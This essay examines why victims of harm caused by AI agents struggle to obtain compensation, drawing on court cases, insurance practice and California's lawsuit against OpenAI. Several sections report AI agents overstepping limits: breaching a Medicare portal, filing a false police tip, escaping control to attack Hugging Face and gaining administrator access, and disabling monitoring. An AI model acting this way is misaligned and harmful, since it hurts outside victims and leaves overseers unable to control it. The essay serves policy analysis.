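Someone harmed by another person's AI agent has to get through five steps before receiving any money. They must notice the harm, find out who deployed the agent, prove that it caused the harm, serve the deployer (formally deliver the court papers) and collect what the court awards. Failing at any step ends the claim. If each step had an 80 percent chance of success, only about a third of victims would be paid:

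0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.33

### C$812 from Air Canada

In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue date, even if they had already travelled. Moffatt bought two flights and applied within a week. The airline refused because its real policy did not allow claims after travel.

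In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Moffatt brought a claim without a lawyer to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims. Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He called that "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website.

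All five steps were easy here. Moffatt learned of the harm when the airline refused the refund, the chatbot was on the airline's site, and Moffatt had kept a screenshot of its answer. An airline is easy to serve and can afford to pay. Rivers ordered it to pay C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees, a total of C$812.02. The decision came about 15 months after Moffatt first applied for the refund.

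Rivers also counted gaps in the evidence against the airline. Air Canada was best placed to show what the reduced fare would have been, but it gave no figure, so he accepted the C$380 per flight that Moffatt remembered from a phone call. The same rule could help people harmed by AI agents. If a deployer can't explain why its logs are missing, a court may assume that the logs would have hurt the deployer's case.

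But the chatbot only gave information, and the customer saw its answer immediately. An agent that acts elsewhere, while its victim isn't watching, is harder to catch.

### Eighty-three days to an email

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent that had been asked to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament:

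| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness in the portal | 88 |
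| 19 September | The prime minister's office has been told | 92 |

OpenAI was responsible for most of the delay. It found the incident while reviewing billions of past test and training runs, then took another four weeks to tell the agency. It wrote to an inbox meant for security tips from the public, where the message went unread for almost 36 hours. *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’ for OpenAI* (Kobie, 2026) reports that officials were furious about the wait.

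The agency might never have found out on its own. OpenAI told it there was no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or deleted anything, so no patient would have had a reason to complain.

In July 2026 an Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, submitted a false tip to the Philadelphia police's website on unsolved murders, and the tip was marked as spam. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

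Delays like these can use up a victim's time to act. If a cardholder learned of a wrong payment as late as Services Australia learned of the breach, they would have only about five weeks left of the usual 120 days to dispute it.

The victim of an attack by AI agents sometimes learns of it before the company running the agents does. Also in July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for about two and a half days. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of the agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack days later. If about 700 agents worked the whole time, they put in about 42,000 hours, or 21 years of work for one person at 2,000 hours a year.

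### A reason to keep quiet

Victims who can't detect the harm depend on the deployer to tell them, and the deployer may lose money by doing so. Suppose a company discovers that its agent caused a stranger $1 million of harm, and the stranger has a 10 percent chance of finding out without help. If the company reports the incident, it pays $1 million. If it stays silent, it can expect to pay $100,000. The law would have to add a $9 million penalty for hiding the incident before silence cost as much as reporting:

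0.1 × ($1 million + $9 million) = $1 million

OpenAI and Anthropic reported their incidents, but perhaps not all of them. California says OpenAI admitted to state investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Some of the undisclosed incidents may have harmed nobody outside the company, leaving no victim to notify, but outsiders can't check this without the records.

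In the Medicare and Philadelphia cases, the deployers also identified themselves, so the victims did not have to take the second step. Such cases make identification look easier than it is, because the public hears about an agent's misconduct mostly when a large company reviews its records and comes forward, or when a capable victim investigates. If someone runs an agent from a private computer and never looks at its logs, the victim may see only an unexplained intrusion, and the case will not appear in any list of AI incidents.

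Registering agents would help, at least with deployers who register. But Blycha and colleagues point out that agents from different organisations may cooperate in something unlawful, such as fixing prices. A victim who traces one of these agents still hasn't found the others.

### Workday and the missing ages

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says he was rejected for more than 100 jobs at companies that used software from Workday, often within minutes of applying. He had no trouble finding a company to sue, and in 2023 he sued Workday for discrimination. The software screens applications, so it is simpler than most AI agents, but the case raises the same problem of proving what an automated system did to a particular person.

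Workday's main defense is that employers made the decisions. In July 2024, the federal court allowed Mobley to argue that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. "Agent" has its ordinary legal meaning here, so the alleged agent is the company, not its software.

On 22 June 2026 Judge Rita Lin let most of the claims continue. She rejected Workday's argument that California's discrimination law doesn't cover applicants and jobs outside the state, because Workday allegedly directed the conduct from its California headquarters (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). She also allowed a claim that the software identifies disabled people through indirect signs, such as gaps in employment. Workday denies wrongdoing and says its technology looks only at qualifications.

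No court has decided whether Workday's software discriminated, and the current dispute is over whether applicants can sue as a group. According to court filings, about 1.1 billion applications were rejected using Workday's tools, far too many for individual lawsuits to cover. In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed a collective action for age discrimination, which people must choose to join, and more than 15,000 have done so.

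On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to break up that group and to refuse permission for separate class actions over race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. To belong to the age group, a person must have been "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" by certain AI features, and Workday argues that for the overwhelming majority of the 15,000 there is no evidence that this happened. Each employer decides whether to switch the features on, and of the employers the applicants named in their statements, 112 had and nearly 500 had not.

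Workday adds that applicants describe the same results, rejection or silence, from both sets of employers. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because most applications for most jobs end that way. Comparing interview rates would be a better test. If applicants over 40 got interviews for 14 percent of their applications where the feature was off and 8 percent where it was on, while younger applicants got 15 percent in both cases, the feature would be the likely cause of the difference.

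That comparison requires knowing everyone's age. According to Workday, the data the applicants obtained in the lawsuit doesn't include ages, and their expert neither analysed age nor gave an opinion on causation. The applicants also can't see which features an employer has switched on and, unlike Moffatt, couldn't have taken a screenshot of the decision.

Judge Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027, about four years after Mobley sued. If she refuses to let the applicants sue together, most of them will probably drop their claims, whether or not the software treated them unfairly.

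### Suing Ooki DAO

A DAO, or decentralised autonomous organisation, is a group whose members hold digital tokens and vote on how to run a set of smart contracts. Ooki DAO ran a platform where people could trade cryptocurrency with borrowed money. The company bZeroX ran the platform before handing control to the DAO, which was not registered as a company and had no directors or office.

The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission sued Ooki DAO in September 2022 for operating an illegal trading platform. It had no address for the DAO, so it sent the papers through the help chat on the DAO's website and posted them in the DAO's online forum. The judge accepted that this gave the members notice, but also told the commission to serve at least one token holder it could identify, and it served bZeroX's two founders.

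Nobody came to court to defend the Ooki DAO, and it lost the case to the CFTC. Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case* quotes Jason Civalleri, a lawyer at the investment company Grayscale, who explained that anyone who appeared might be treated as a member and become personally liable.

In June 2023, a judge in the US District Court for the Northern District of California entered a default judgment in *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Ooki DAO* (2023) and ordered the DAO to pay $643,542. He held that the DAO was a "person" under the statute and could therefore be liable (CFTC, 2023). He also banned it from trading and ordered it to shut down its website, an order that extended to the companies that hosted the site or registered its address. The law firm Katten notes that he also found he had jurisdiction over the DAO.

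The case took less than nine months, far less than *Quoine v B2C2*, because nobody contested it. The case shows that a court can hold a group liable even when it has no company behind it. But the regulator had advantages that most victims of an AI agent would lack. The DAO had a public website and forum, and its founders were known. The regulator also had its own lawyers and did not need the money.

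Collecting the penalty is harder than imposing it. A judge can order a hosting company to take down a website, but can't remove smart contracts from a blockchain that way. The regulator had separately found the founders liable, as members, for debts arising from the DAO's violations, and they and bZeroX had agreed to pay $250,000. If courts treated other token holders the same way, a creditor could pursue any rich member it could identify, but members would be safe as long as nobody could connect them to their tokens.

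An AI agent with an unknown owner could be even harder to sue. A victim might send court papers through the agent's own chat window, as the regulator did with the DAO. A judge would then have to decide whether the owner was likely to see them. If not, a default judgment would deny the owner the right to notice, and it might still be worthless to the victim.

### What insurers exclude and cover

When a deployer is known but has little money, the victim's best hope of compensation is often the deployer's insurer. Some American insurers have begun to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for the industry, introduced exclusions for generative AI that insurers can add to general liability policies from January 2026.

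The Financial Times reported in November 2025, in *Insurers retreat from AI cover as risk of multibillion-dollar claims mounts*, that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked regulators for permission to offer policies with AI exclusions. WR Berkley's proposed wording would exclude claims involving any actual or alleged use of AI. AIG said it had no plans at the time to use its exclusions.

Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. In 2025 Armilla began offering a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for losses caused by chatbots and other AI tools that perform worse than expected. If a chatbot gave correct answers 95 percent of the time when the insurer assessed it and later only 85 percent, the policy could pay for the resulting losses. It might not cover a single disastrous mistake by a tool whose overall performance hasn't declined.

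Insurers worry more about thousands of losses at once than about one large loss. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 deployers, and each has a 1 percent chance a year of causing a $1 million loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect to pay about $10 million a year and will very rarely pay more than $20 million. If all 1,000 use the same model and one faulty update could cause all the losses together, the insurer has a 1 percent chance each year of paying $1 billion. The average is still $10 million, but the insurer needs $1 billion in reserve instead of $20 million.

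Compulsory insurance is therefore harder to provide for AI agents than for cars, although it looked like the best way to cover harm by deployers with too little money. Insurers can cap what they pay for any one event, but victims of the largest failures would then recover only part of their losses. Governments already share the cost of some insured catastrophes, such as terrorist attacks, and might have to do the same for failures of AI agents.

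### California's suit against OpenAI

A state can bring a case that no victim would bring. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. California alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its safety practices. The state is suing under two laws, one against unfair and deceptive business practices and one against public nuisances, which are activities that interfere with rights shared by a whole community.

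The California Attorney General argues that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous, with their usual protections removed, in an environment with known flaws. OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, and California says that in the weeks before the attack the company ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. This is an ordinary argument about carelessness that does not depend on the agents' intentions, and a judge could accept it without a new theory of machine conduct.

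Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that don't follow its instructions or goals. No court has ruled on any of the allegations.

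The case avoids several obstacles that stop private claims. OpenAI had already acknowledged that the agents were its own, the company is easy to serve, and the state doesn't have to prove what any victim lost. Getting the records is still difficult. Bonta's office served a subpoena on 30 September. California says OpenAI responded to its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, while OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. If a state with subpoena powers struggles to get an agent's records, a small business whose files an agent has wiped will probably struggle more.

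California wants up to $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. The total depends almost entirely on what the court counts as a violation:

| One violation for each | Number | Penalty for two defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control that OpenAI admitted | 80 | $400,000 |
| Agent in the Hugging Face attack | 700 | $3.5 million |
| Customer misled about safety (invented number) | 1 million | $5 billion |

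The first two sums would hardly matter to a company of OpenAI's size. The state's other requests may matter more. It wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations, and it wants the court to order changes in how the company works. Such an order would affect the agents' conduct more directly than a fine. But a judge would have to decide what counts as a safe way to test an advanced model, then supervise the company's compliance for years.

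Penalties would go to the state, not to Hugging Face, which found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets. The company and its customers would have to claim their losses separately.

The suit could also make companies more cautious about publishing incidents. Boone reports that Bonta cites OpenAI's admission that its agents had disabled monitoring, and its later research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. If OpenAI had published neither, Bonta would have had less evidence. A court could offset this by reducing penalties for companies that report early and in full.

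### Does the threat of paying change what agents do?

An AI agent loses nothing when its developer pays a fine, but it might still behave better if it knew that a real person would suffer. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has some evidence on this. During one of its tests in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project. The institute found that no harm resulted, and later replayed the situation.

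The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower its attack rate. When researchers asked the model separately about such an attack, it often said the attack would be harmful, so it could recognise the harm without acting on that knowledge.

The institute did not test whether legal threats change a model's behavior. To do that, researchers could give a model the same task with no warning, with a warning that a certain shortcut is illegal, and with a warning that its developer would be sued. If the threat of a lawsuit made no difference, that would support Kolt's doubts about using penalties on agents. If the model did behave differently, it might only be because it guessed that it was being tested.

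Newer Claude models attacked less often in the same scenario, but they also more often stated that they were being tested. If the improvement is real, it came from changes that Anthropic made and not from anything the agents feared. The threat of liability therefore has to work on the people who train, test and deploy agents. Three companies changed something after an incident:

| Company | What it changed or promised | Pressure at the time |
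|---|---|---|
| Air Canada | Said in February 2023 that it had noted the misleading answer so it could update the chatbot | A customer's complaint, a year before the tribunal's order |
| OpenAI | Said in August 2026 that it was isolating its tests better, restricting internet access and adding monitoring | Wide publicity and questions from 15 states, before California sued |
| Anthropic | Suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, as it announced in October 2026 | Incidents on real websites, some of them run by government agencies |

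All of these companies made the change without waiting for a court order. Air Canada is the clearest case. It promised a correction after Moffatt complained, but paid no compensation until it had lost.

The other two changes are harder to interpret. The coalition of 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI in August (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*), and OpenAI published its report on the incident on 26 August. Its lawyers must have expected lawsuits by then, so the changes may have been partly a response to the law, even though no state had yet sued over the attack. They could equally have been meant to reassure customers.

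Apart from any pressure from courts or customers, OpenAI had another reason to isolate its agents better, which was to protect itself. California says that a swarm of OpenAI's experimental agents compromised the company's own systems and gained administrator access to critical ones. A company has much less reason of its own to prevent harm that falls only on other people, such as a false tip to the police, so the threat of liability matters most for that kind of harm.

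Comparing companies that face different laws would be a better test, but the largest developers sell their models almost everywhere and tend to make the same changes in every market. Smaller deployers would be easier to compare because many operate in only one state or country. Researchers could check whether deployers under stricter rules give their agents lower spending limits or test updates for longer.

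Publicity can't replace the law for every deployer. OpenAI and Anthropic have to answer to customers, investors and governments, and reporters cover their mistakes. A little-known three-person start-up can close after an incident and reopen under a new name. If nobody knows who deployed the agent, publicity can't damage the deployer's reputation and a court can't order the deployer to pay.
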